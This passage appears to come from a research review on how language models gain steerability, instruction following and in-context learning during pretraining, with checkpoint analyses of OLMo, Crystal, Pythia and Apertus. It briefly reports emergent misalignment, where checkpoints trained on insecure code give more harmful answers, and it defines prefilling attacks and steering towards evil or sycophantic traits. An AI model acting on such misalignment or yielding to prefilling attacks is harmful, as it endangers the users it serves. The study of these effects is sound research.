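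### Whether the sudden onset comes from the score

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that some abilities seem to emerge suddenly only because of how researchers score them. If a test gives credit only when the entire answer is right, steady progress on the parts barely raises the score until the model gets each part right almost every time.

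If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right independently with probability 0.7, it gets the whole answer right 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% of the time. At 0.8 this rises to 10.7%, at 0.9 to 34.9%, and at 0.95 to 59.9%. A steady rise in accuracy per token therefore produces a much steeper rise in the score for whole answers.

She and colleagues cite this paper in their review of earlier work but do not apply its argument to their own results. The argument does not apply in its simplest form, because ChatGPT rated anger on a graded scale and so could give partial credit. However, a reply to an insult tends to open with either an apology or a counterattack, and the rest follows from the opening. Slightly stronger steering could switch the opening from one to the other and so change the rating of the whole reply.

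The ID scores are continuous, so they don't have this problem. For anger, they rise between 48% and 68% of training, a span of about 185 billion tokens, so the underlying change may have been more gradual than the ratings suggest. But the scores use the same principal components as the steering, so a sudden improvement in a component would affect both.

Accuracy on the multiple-choice tests has a threshold too. If steering raises the probability of the correct option from 0.20 to 0.28 while a wrong option stays at 0.30, the answer is still wrong. It becomes right only when that probability passes 0.30. Measuring the probability directly would show the earlier improvement.

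For OLMo-3, the choice of threshold can move the onset by hundreds of billions of tokens. The table shows when the results of Moskvoretskii and colleagues first reach each of three effect-size thresholds.

| Required rise in trait score | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 29.4 billion | 12.6 billion | 12.6 billion |
| 20 points | 29.4 billion | 41.9 billion | 41.9 billion |
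| 30 points | never | 415 billion | 1.25 trillion |

With a threshold of 30 points, the onset for sycophancy comes before the 975 billion tokens reported for anger in Crystal, and the onset for impoliteness comes after. Repeating the experiment would change some of these dates, because neighbouring checkpoints often differ by chance. The judges' scales are also not equivalent. Even so, a team looking for a large visible effect could have dated onset in the same OLMo-3 results much later than a team looking for a significant one. At 12.6 billion tokens, the effect for evil was 9.7 points out of 100. That is equivalent to about one point out of 10 on ChatGPT's scale, which She and colleagues might not have counted as notable.

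The extraction filter adds another threshold at the start of the OLMo-3 curves. A less strict filter might give an earlier onset, which would widen the gap with Crystal, but a more sensitive measure of anger could narrow it.

### Does expression always come before steering?

The Crystal model could express anger on request before She and colleagues could steer it to anger. Their method could have found the opposite order, because they made the steering vectors from prewritten texts and did not need the checkpoint to write angrily first. The order they observed was therefore not built into the method, though it depends on the quality of the vectors and how strongly they were applied.

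The OLMo-3 results cannot confirm that a model must express a trait before it can be steered towards it, because the method of Moskvoretskii and colleagues requires continuations that express the trait. Expression therefore has to come first or at the same checkpoint. Their results suggest that the model need not express the trait often. In Apertus, prompts for humour seldom succeeded before the last checkpoints, yet the paper describes steering towards humour as more effective than in OLMo-3. These results don't show whether steering would work in a model that cannot express the trait at all.

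To test the order fairly, researchers would need vectors that do not depend on the checkpoint's own writing. They could use prewritten texts at the earliest OLMo-3 checkpoints, or take vectors from later ones. They would also need a measure that works before the model can write coherently, such as the change in the probability it assigns to a malicious continuation relative to a kind one. If steering changed these probabilities at an earlier checkpoint than a description of Alex did, expression would not have to come first. For now, the order found in Crystal is a result for one model and one steering method.

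### An experiment that could decide

A direct comparison would use both extraction methods on the same checkpoints of both models. It should include early checkpoints from Crystal's first phase and cover anger, evil and impoliteness in each model. The two methods differ in several ways at once, so the researchers should also separate their parts:

- For each kind of text, prewritten pairs or filtered continuations, they would compute both a principal component and a difference of means, with the sign of each component set so that it points towards the trait.
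- They would add every vector at the same layer, at several strengths between perhaps 0.1 and 0.8 of the average activation length, and score coherence as well as the trait.
- They would test the untouched base checkpoint on sentence continuations, then repeat the test after brief dialogue training, with replies to users as well.
- They would run random directions and vectors from shuffled labels at the same strengths, with several seeds each.
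- Alongside the judge's scores, they would record how steering changes the probability of fixed angry and calm continuations.

The possible outcomes point to different causes. If principal components start to work late in both models while mean differences work early, the extraction method explains much of the gap. If Crystal's base checkpoints respond early but stop responding after dialogue training, that training is the cause. An early response at some strengths, but not at a fixed coefficient of 10 or 40, would suggest that the choice of strength is the cause. If Crystal still responds hundreds of billions of tokens later than OLMo-3 under every matched condition, the difference probably lies in the models or their training data. Results from phase 1 would then show whether the switch to code interrupted an ability Crystal already had.

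The experiment would not require training a model from scratch. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and Crystal is about the same size as OLMo-3.

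## Drawing instruction following out of partly trained models

Before trying to steer each Crystal checkpoint, she and her colleagues briefly trained it on dialogue so that it would reply to the user. If brief training is enough, a base model may already have learned which answers suit which requests, and may need only a small change to produce them. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* by fine-tuning base models on data that lacked much of what instruction tuning normally teaches.

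### Training on answers alone

Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good answers, so that each answer becomes more probable after its request. Earlier work had shown that about 1,000 pairs could be enough to teach a model to follow instructions. Hewitt and his colleagues trained two base models, Llama-2 7B and the February 2024 version of OLMo 7B, on only the answers from LIMA, a set of 1,030 pairs, leaving the user's turn empty. This "response tuning" shows a model what good answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request.

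They compared each tuned model with a copy of its base model that was instruction-tuned on the full pairs. Both answered the requests in AlpacaEval, a public test set, and a judge model chose the better answer, with an adjustment for length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good. The models always wrote their most probable next token, so a good answer that was only the second most probable continuation did not count.

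| Training or change | Llama-2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematics word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | not reported |

(Win rates against the instruction-tuned model, from Hewitt and colleagues. Their introduction gives 23.7% for poems, but their results table gives that figure for mathematics and 22.9% for poems.)

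The response-tuned models came close to the instruction-tuned ones, although nothing in their fine-tuning data linked answers to requests. The team checked two ways the link could have got in anyway. The markers that open each turn contain the words "user" and "assistant", which might suggest a conversation, but replacing them with "A" and "B" only lowered Llama's win rate to 41.8%. About a tenth of the LIMA answers begin by restating the request, and rewriting those answers left OLMo's win rate at 43.3%.

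The base models also usually assigned a higher probability to a request's real answer than to the answer to a different request. Llama-2 did so 80.4% of the time before instruction tuning and 77.4% after, while OLMo did so 74.5% of the time before and 74.3% after. Guessing would give 50%. A model could do well on this test just by matching topics, since an answer about tiramisu shares words with a request for a tiramisu recipe. The answers that the response-tuned models wrote are therefore stronger evidence.

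### Training on one narrow task

Response tuning still shows the model a wide range of good answers. To test whether it needs that range, Hewitt and colleagues trained the same base models on one kind of task at a time, using between 374 and 1,000 examples. A model trained only to write poems from titles still gave an ordinary prose explanation when asked how the US states got their names.

The narrow training still affected the answers. The model trained on mathematics problems used their notation when answering very similar questions. For most other requests it wrote ordinary answers, but ended them with four hash signs and a number, as every solution in its training data does.

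The exception was the model trained on chess games, which answered almost everything with a chess game and had about the same win rate as the base model. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because the games have such predictable openings. Chess training also teaches a model to write something in the assistant's turn and then stop, so learning to do that is not enough to produce instruction following.

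### Three rules in place of training

Many different kinds of fine-tuning might work if the change they need to make is simple. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues wrote a set of rules that adjusts the base model's token probabilities without changing its weights. At every step, the rules give each possible next token w a score r, and the new probability is

p(w) = p_base(w) · e^r(w) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A score of 0 leaves a token's weight unchanged, a score of 1 multiplies it by about 2.7, and a score of −4 divides it by about 55. The three rules set these scores:

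- **Stop sooner.** The token that ends the text gets 15 × n/250, where n is the number of tokens in the answer so far. This multiplies its weight by about 20 after 50 tokens and by about 8,000 after 150.
- **Change 15 tokens everywhere.** Three tokens that appear in the turn markers get −4, two forms of "I" get −5, "We" gets −3, "What" gets −5 and "should" gets −6. Six tokens used for layout, such as the line break, get +1, and so does the exclamation mark. (The weight for "What" comes from the published code, which seems to differ from the paper's table.)
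- **Avoid repetition.** Every token already used in the answer gets −1.5. In the published code, this penalty also covers the tokens in the user's request, which would discourage the model from repeating it.

A made-up example shows how much such changes can affect the output. Suppose a user asks how the US states got their names, and the base model's most probable next tokens are the bracket that begins a turn marker (60%), "I" (20%), "What" (10%) and "The" (5%), with the remaining 5% spread over many other tokens. The base model would start a new turn. The rules cut the first three probabilities to about 1.1%, 0.13% and 0.07% and leave the rest unchanged. After rescaling, "The" has a probability of 44% and becomes the first word of the answer.

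Once an answer has begun, the base model can produce most of the rest itself, because the likeliest continuation is usually more of the answer. Hewitt and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which found that a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a good response anyway. According to *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), the same study found that the tokens that change are mostly stylistic, such as transitional words, while the knowledge comes from the base model.

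This alone would not show that the change is simple, since choosing the right fifth of the tokens could be difficult. The rules are stronger evidence because they contain no information about what any request means, so the base model must be what fits the answer to the request.

Llama-2 won 24.4% of comparisons with all three rules, 10.4% without the rule for stopping, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the changes to the 15 tokens. Much of the improvement therefore depends on stopping once the answer is complete. A base model that answers correctly but then keeps writing more questions would lose most comparisons.

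The rules show that a simple change can be enough to make a model follow instructions, but they don't show that fine-tuning makes the same change. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the scores by hand, using 56 test requests, and thought only one of the three answers they printed was really good. In a blog post also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt writes that models trained on a single task probably do not learn these rules.

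### Fine-tuning at different points in pretraining

Hewitt and colleagues tuned only finished base models, so their results don't show when the ability develops. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the 1-billion-parameter OLMo's pretraining on 3 trillion tokens. They also tested the finished Llama-3 8B, whose intermediate checkpoints are not public.

They trained a separate copy of each checkpoint on each of four tasks, using 6,000 examples per task. The tasks were summarising news (XSum), writing questions (SocialIQa), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and recognising paraphrases (PAWS). In a second experiment, they instruction-tuned each checkpoint on TÜLU, a mixture of instruction datasets, and tested the tuned models on question answering and common-sense reasoning.

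The experiment most relevant to control varied the wording of the test prompts. One version used the same labels as the fine-tuning data, such as "Summary:". Another described the task in ordinary language, for example by asking the model to read a text and summarize it. A third gave the inputs and outputs without describing the task. Each version included four worked examples.

Early checkpoints did well only when the prompt matched the format they had been fine-tuned on. Late checkpoints did about as well with the plain-language instruction. Sun and Dredze conclude that fine-tuning teaches a model the format of a task, while further pretraining improves its ability to use instructions. The prompt without a description did worst, so the four examples were not enough on their own. However, the label and the instruction both name the task, so a late checkpoint might be responding to the word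 "summary" rather than to the whole request.

The timing is also rough. The listed checkpoints include steps 1,000 and 18,000, but the next is at step 342,000. If the last numbered checkpoint, at step 738,000, marks roughly the end of the 3 trillion tokens, the gap runs from about 73 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens. OLMo-3 became steerable towards three character traits at 12.6 billion tokens, so these checkpoints cannot show whether instructions begin to work before or after steering.

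In *BOSE*, Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025) saw a similar problem in their own models of 1 and 2 billion parameters. Early checkpoints could not answer in the required form, which made their test scores fluctuate. The team replaced detailed instructions with worked examples and a short template, and turned multiple-choice questions into sentences to complete. This usually made scores rise more steadily, though not on every test. A low score on a conventional test can therefore mean that an early checkpoint has failed to follow the instructions, even if it has learned the material.

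### What fine-tuning adds and removes

Sun and Dredze's other results are mostly about task scores. They split the tests into those the base model improved on during pretraining and those it did not. The table shows how much fine-tuning changed the average score in each group.

| Pretraining step | Tests the base model learned | Tests it did not learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.048 | +0.062 |
| 18,000 | +0.048 | +0.149 |
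| 342,000 | +0.004 | +0.286 |
| 424,000 | +0.010 | +0.297 |
| 505,000 | +0.030 | +0.304 |
| 592,000 | +0.027 | +0.297 |
| 738,000 | +0.021 | +0.264 |
| Final model | −0.005 | +0.290 |

Fine-tuning hardly helped on tests where the base model had already improved, such as HellaSwag. On MNLI, the base model's score stayed flat throughout pretraining, but later checkpoints did better after fine-tuning, so pretraining had improved something useful that the base model's own answers did not show. The paper states at one point that earlier checkpoints gain more from fine-tuning, but in its table, the gains on tests where the base model had not improved grow until step 505,000.

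These gains are weaker evidence of a hidden ability than the results of Hewitt's response tuning. The 6,000 examples include the correct answers, so a later checkpoint may just learn the task faster. Response tuning doesn't show the model which answer goes with which request, so a model that follows instructions afterward must have learned that link earlier.

Theor way researchers read a model's answer also affects its score. When the finished base model generated text freely, it scored 0 on all four classification tests that Sun and Dredze used in this comparison. When they instead took the most probable of the allowed labels as its answer, it scored 0.33 on MNLI and 0.56 on PAWS. Guessing among MNLI's three labels would also score about 0.33, so on that test the base model failed to produce a usable label and showed little sign that it could identify the right one.

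Fine-tuning could also damage other abilities. Models trained on classification lost an average of 61.4% of their score on writing tasks, regardless of the stage of pretraining. This matters for control because a model trained to give one-word labels may no longer respond properly to a request for a summary. Models trained on writing tasks kept their classification scores, but the base model scored only around chance on those tests, so they had little to lose. Training on PAWS even lowered scores on other paraphrase tests.

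### Whether long pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

More pretraining can eventually make the fine-tuned model worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares instruction-tuned checkpoints of the same 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several reasoning and knowledge tests, although the base model had improved on the tests over the same period. The researchers call this decline after fine-tuning "catastrophic overtraining". They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

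The gains Sun and Dredze measured fell from 0.304 at about 2.1 trillion tokens to 0.264 at about 3 trillion. This fits the pattern, but the gain rose to 0.290 for the final model. Nearby checkpoints can also differ before any fine-tuning. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 generalised better at 4.5 trillion tokens than at 4.9 trillion.

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights. They pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models that had been pretrained longer. As pretraining went on, the base model at first improved faster than this harm grew, but later the harm grew faster. Fine-tuning had a similar effect, and on some tasks the decline remained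 even when they used the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model.

A simple mathematical model shows how this can happen. The team considered a network made of two d × d matrices multiplied together, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the error. But if noise with variance γ² is added to every weight, the new feature also brings an extra error of 2dγ²σ, because the noise is multiplied by the feature's weights. The error of the noisy network therefore changes by

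(2dγ² − σ) · σ

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the error by 3, while learning one of strength 0.4 raises it by 0.04. Without noise, learning the weak feature would also have lowered the error. Longer pretraining adds ever weaker features, and after some point each new one makes the disturbed network worse.

Growing sensitivity would make dialogue training disrupt the late checkpoints most, which also counts against that training as the cause of Crystal's late onset. However, Springer and colleagues measured general performance, not the response to a steering vector.

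The learning rate complicates the OLMo results. All the public checkpoints come from one run, in which the learning rate fell during training, so later checkpoints were trained on more text and also have a lower learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes overtraining to the falling rate. Its explanation depends on sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves upwards in the steepest direction around the current weights.

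For a single weight w with loss ½λw², the sharpness is λ, and each gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. The weight settles only if λ is below 2/η; otherwise it jumps back and forth across the minimum without getting closer. A lower learning rate therefore lets training settle in sharper regions, where later changes to the weights do more damage. Rofin and colleagues note that no one has definitively proved that large language models follow this rule, though several studies have found results consistent with it.

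Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect of the learning rate separately from that of the amount of text. They pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with several learning rate schedules, then fine-tuned them on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model with a constant learning rate averaged 0.8 points below the best model with a falling rate. After fine-tuning, it was 1.1 points ahead. The 1-billion-parameter model went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 ahead. The constant rate also left the models in flatter regions of the loss landscape, as the sharpness explanation predicts. But the score after fine-tuning averages AlpacaEval with tests of knowledge and truthfulness, so it does not show how much of the gain came from better instruction following.

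Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during pretraining, may matter too. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from fine-tuning, even some that performed worse as base models. Stronger weight decay also made representations more linearly separable, the property that She and colleagues connect with steering.

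The learning rate during fine-tuning may also affect steering vectors. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at different rates and compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. Higher rates lowered general test scores more and rotated the main directions of the residual stream further from those of the base model. A steering vector taken from the base model might therefore work less well after fine-tuning at a high rate, though Rofin and colleagues did not test this.

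### Instruction data in the pretraining text

A base model may follow instructions easily because its pretraining text already included them. Hewitt and colleagues raise this objection to their own results, since developers increasingly add instruction data during pretraining. They could not rule this out for Llama-2. For the OLMo version they used, they cite a public discussion on the corpus's project page as evidence that the developers had not deliberately included any. The two models gave similar results, so deliberately adding instruction data does not seem to be necessary for the effect.

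The word "deliberately" still allows for a lot of relevant text. Web pages contain exercises with solutions, FAQs, forum answers and, in recent corpora, conversations copied from chatbots. A model learns directly from these requests and answers through ordinary text prediction. The finding that response tuning can bring out a link learned earlier therefore still holds, but it shows less about where the link came from.

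The question is harder to settle for newer models. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) reports that a small amount of instruction data was enough to make the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B follow instructions. The ability could come from ordinary text and code, or from instructions already in the model's pretraining data. OLMo-3's developers state that its midtraining data include instructions, so testing the finished base model cannot separate the two explanations either.

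Its predecessor, OLMo-2, improved substantially in this later stage on How2Bench, a test of writing step-by-step procedures. *How2Everything* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 8.8 to 10.4 over the last fifth of main pretraining, or roughly 780 billion tokens, then to 22.3 after midtraining and 27.4 after post-training. In a 1-billion-parameter version, midtraining raised the score from 1.6 to 6.4, and post-training did not raise it further.

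The same model also became better at producing answers it could already recognise. In a test of learning from the prompt, *From Copying to Composition* (2026) found that OLMo-2 7B ranked the correct form first on 53% of prompts at the end of the main stage, but wrote it on only 17%. These figures rose to 64% and 22% after 5 billion tokens of midtraining, and to 69% and 30% in the released model.

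Midtraining adds so little text that the amount of training is unlikely to be the cause. The change in the data is a plausible cause, but developers usually also lower the learning rate further in midtraining. A run that kept the old data while lowering the rate would show how much the new data contributed.

Sun and Dredze chose the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, which has only one stage of pretraining, so its growing ability to use plain-language instructions cannot have come from a late switch to special data. Pythia would allow an even cleaner test. Its corpus, the Pile, predates ChatGPT and so contains no ChatGPT conversations, though it does include human questions and answers. Researchers could apply Hewitt's response tuning and rules to Pythia's checkpoints to see when each method begins to produce useful answers.

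## Copying the prompt or inferring the task

A base model can often do a task without any fine-tuning if the prompt contains a few solved examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is one of the main ways to control a base model by prompting. The model can extend a superficial pattern in the examples, or it can work out which task they illustrate. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that the same model can switch between these behaviors from one checkpoint to the next.

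### One prompt, two answers

One test item from Wen and colleagues shows three solved arithmetic problems, 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the series of answers 1, 2, 3 will answer 4, while one that treats each answer as the result of its own problem will answer 8. They call the first model a parrot and the second intelligent, and they call sudden changes between the two modes "mode-hopping". More neutral names for the modes are surface copying and inferring the task.

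The full test uses 32 solved sums with the answers 1 to 32, so copying the pattern gives 33. To score an item, the team compares the probabilities the model assigns to 33 and to the correct answer. If 33 gets 0.30 and the correct answer gets 0.45, the item counts as correct. The model doesn't have to write a well-formed reply, so a failure to follow instructions cannot lower the score.

The whole suite has 27 datasets in six groups.

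| Group | What the prompt shows | Question | Surface answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped | "a smile on your face" | positive | negative |
| Repeated answer | equations that all have the answer 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | sums with the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on | 68 − 60 | next in the series | 8 |
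| Plausible claims | claims that are as true or false as they sound | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | false | true |
| Intuitive answers | no examples | A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Historical persona | about 100 minor facts about one person, such as Hitler | Who is your doctor? | none defined | Theo Morell |

(Examples from Wen and colleagues, some shortened.)

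"Copying" describes some of these mistakes better than others. With flipped labels, the surface answer comes from what the model learned about sentiment in pretraining, and the prompt contradicts it. A model could therefore get credit for inferring the task by copying the label of the most similar review in the prompt. With repeated answers, copying from the prompt is the mistake, so the same mechanism could raise a model's score on flipped labels and lower its score on repeated answers.

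### Swings between neighbouring checkpoints

The team ran the suite on OLMo-3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). The May 2026 version of *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* reports hundreds of available checkpoints for OLMo-3 and just over 40 for Apertus. The main analysis uses only checkpoints from the general pretraining stage, for which the developers shuffled the data, so a planned change of data cannot explain the results.

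On the sums, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Guessing between the two answers would give about 50%, so a score of 0% means the model consistently preferred the next number in the series.

The persona test shows a narrower instability. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the same model was about 90% accurate at naming Hitler from the facts, but its accuracy on questions that needed a further step, such as the name of his doctor, still swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

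The choice of checkpoint also affected the results of fine-tuning. Earlier work found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. After the same insecure-code training, some OLMo-3 checkpoints became more likely to choose harmful answers and others became slightly less likely.

Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable throughout pretraining. In most prompts, the surface pattern and the intended task lead to the same answer, so a model could switch from following one to following the other without changing its score. Average loss can also hide changes. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) reported that the loss on individual examples can suddenly rise or fall while the loss over the whole corpus falls smoothly.

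Apertus alternated too, but its checkpoints are hundreds of billions of tokens apart, so they cannot show whether its behaviour also changes within 20 billion tokens.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Studies of attention heads suggest how one model could produce both kinds of answer. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

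An induction head continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. If token B followed token A earlier in the prompt, the first head adds information about A to the model's representation of B. When A appears again, the second head uses this information to find B and makes it more likely as the next token. In the repeated-answer test, 83 follows every earlier answer marker, so an induction head would favour 83 after the last one.

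This does not fully explain the answer 33 in the sums, because 33 doesn't have to appear in the prompt. Wen and colleagues point to successor heads. Other researchers found that these heads promote the next item in an ordered series.

Function-vector heads carry a representation of the task itself. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a small number of heads do this, and that the resulting vector can make a model do the task even when the prompt has no examples. A function vector is therefore much like a steering vector for a task.

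Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identified these heads as follows.

1. Give the model prompts with ten examples of a task, such as hot → cold and big → small, and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that hot might now lead to small and the examples no longer show the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts.
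4. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. If it goes from 0.05 to 0.15, the head scores 0.10 on that prompt.

They then summed the average outputs of the top 2% of heads to make a function vector. In most of the models they tested, adding this vector about a third of the way up the network restored most of the accuracy lost by shuffling.

To find out which attention heads a model needs, researchers replaced the outputs of selected heads with uninformative averages in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads clearly lowered accuracy on tasks shown by examples, and the effect was larger in bigger models. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads that were not also strong function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

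Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, but they measured it by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, which shows how much the model benefits from a longer context. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more for this measure in all but the smallest models, while function-vector heads mattered more for doing tasks from examples.

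Real models use more than these two kinds of head. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) trained models to infer tasks from examples and found that different circuits emerged in several phases. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has another set of heads that carry task representations, and that few of them are also function-vector heads.

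### When the heads form

Induction heads form very early in pretraining. Olsson and colleagues found that their measure of in-context learning improved abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, as induction heads formed. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared in Pythia models around step 1,000 of 143,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and kept getting stronger until the end of training. The Pythia figures are approximate because the study used only eight checkpoints per model.

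Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, derived a formula for when induction heads form:

N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38

N is the number of training tokens, B the number of sequences in a batch, C the number of tokens in a sequence, and T a constant of about 574,000. The formula omits model size, which made no significant difference. Its predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed dates in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

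For Crystal's batches of 2,112 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 1.3 billion tokens, or 300 steps. This is a rough estimate because the batches are about twice as large as any the researchers tested, but Crystal almost certainly had induction heads long before the first steering test at about 410 billion tokens.

Longer sequences can speed up or delay the formation of induction heads, depending on the task. According to the formula, doubling the sequence length cuts the number of updates needed by about a third, although the model processes more tokens in total. But Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that in a minimal copying task, the time needed grows with the square of the sequence length, so doubling the length would quadruple it. In ordinary text, a longer sequence contains more repeated pairs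 of tokens to learn from, whereas in a pure retrieval task it mainly makes the right token harder to find. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study.

Aoyama and colleagues note that OLMo's public checkpoints probably start too late to show induction heads forming. Likewise, the first checkpoints that Wen and colleagues could test would already have been able to copy.

Many function-vector heads in Pythia started as induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. This makes it unlikely that mode-hopping comes from heads repeatedly changing type. However, with eight checkpoints, they could easily have missed a brief collapse like the one at 2.19 trillion tokens in OLMo-3.

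Both kinds of head may also keep working while the balance between them shifts. Suppose inference raises the logit, or raw score, of the correct answer and copying raises that of a wrong answer, leaving the correct answer ahead by 0.2. The correct answer then gets 55% of their combined probability. If further training moves the balance by 0.4 towards copying, it gets 45%. If every test item were this finely balanced, accuracy would fall from 100% to 0%, although both mechanisms would still be present.

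Wen and colleagues did not measure any attention heads. In their May version, they described the two modes as distinct algorithms in distinct circuits, but in the September paper they describe them more cautiously as different kinds of computation.

### Small and large models

The smaller OLMo-3 copied more consistently. Throughout pretraining, it scored near 0% on one repeated-answer test, which involved counting letters. It also kept giving the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem and to a similar puzzle about lily pads. On IMDB film reviews with flipped labels, small models consistently followed the sentiment they had learned in pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter model inferred the task more often, but its results swung more on some tests because it switched between copying and inferring. A small model can therefore look more stable because it always fails.

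Larger models had no advantage at the same amount of training computation, which is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 at 5.9 trillion tokens had therefore used about as much computation as the 32-billion-parameter model at 1.3 trillion. The larger model's advantage could come from using more computation on the same text as well as from having more parameters. Of two finished models, the larger one is still more likely to infer the task.

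Scores on different datasets also rose and fell together more in larger models. But the average correlation was usually low, so even a large model is rarely in the same mode on all tasks at once.

### Whether the model, the test or chance causes the swings

The largest swing is too big for the choice of test items to explain. The sums test has 494 items, so at 81% accuracy the standard error from that choice is about 1.8 percentage points. The team also averaged every result over four random selections of examples for the prompt. The persona scores are less certain because there were only five questions per person. The model answered each question 200 times, but a few questions could still cause large swings.

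Accuracy can exaggerate a small change, as the example with the shifting balance shows. The team therefore also measured the probability of the correct answer minus that of the surface answer, and the swings remained. But in that example, this difference would also change sign, from +0.10 to −0.10. A change of sign alone does not show whether the model changed a lot or was already giving the two answers nearly equal probability.

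The test format affects where the tipping point is. At matched checkpoints, scores on SST-2 and IMDB, two sets of film reviews with flipped labels, had a correlation of only 0.43. Wen and colleagues suspect that the longer IMDB reviews contain more words such as "happy" and "sad", which favour the learned labels. When they paraphrased the reviews, scores on the original and paraphrased versions rose and fell closely together. The swings therefore reflect a real change in the model, but that change may apply only to a particular kind of prompt. In the tests with solved examples, each dataset has a fixed number of examples per prompt, from 4 to 100. Varying that number would show how much a result depends on it.

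The researchers also tested whether the swings come from the weights jumping back and forth during training. They trained a checkpoint for one more step on random pretraining data, and its answers hardly changed, even at a high learning rate. This rules out a reversal at every step, but neighbouring checkpoints are thousands of steps apart, so many small changes could still add up.

They suggest that general and superficial mechanisms compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the latest training data help determine which one dominates. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a similar competition in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. They tested 17 checkpoints of each of several models, including Crystal and Amber. They used prompts with random labels to measure whether a model could recognise a familiar task, and prompts with arbitrary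 symbols as labels to measure whether it could learn a new mapping.

In some models, the two scores moved in opposite directions by more than one percentage point in over half of the intervals. But two unrelated scores fluctuating at random would also move in opposite directions about half the time, so this is weak evidence of competition. Wang and colleagues also found that their measure of competition was generally lower in larger Pythia models, as expected under the capacity explanation.

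### Choosing checkpoints and training data

Wen and colleagues propose using their suite to choose a checkpoint for post-training. They gave the same further training to two checkpoints of the larger OLMo-3, one that did well across the suite (at 4.5 trillion tokens) and one that did badly (at 4.9 trillion). After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general post-training that included 1,000 safety examples, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% on resistance to prefilling attacks and the later one scored 21%. In these attacks, an attacker writes the start of a compliant answer and the model continues it.

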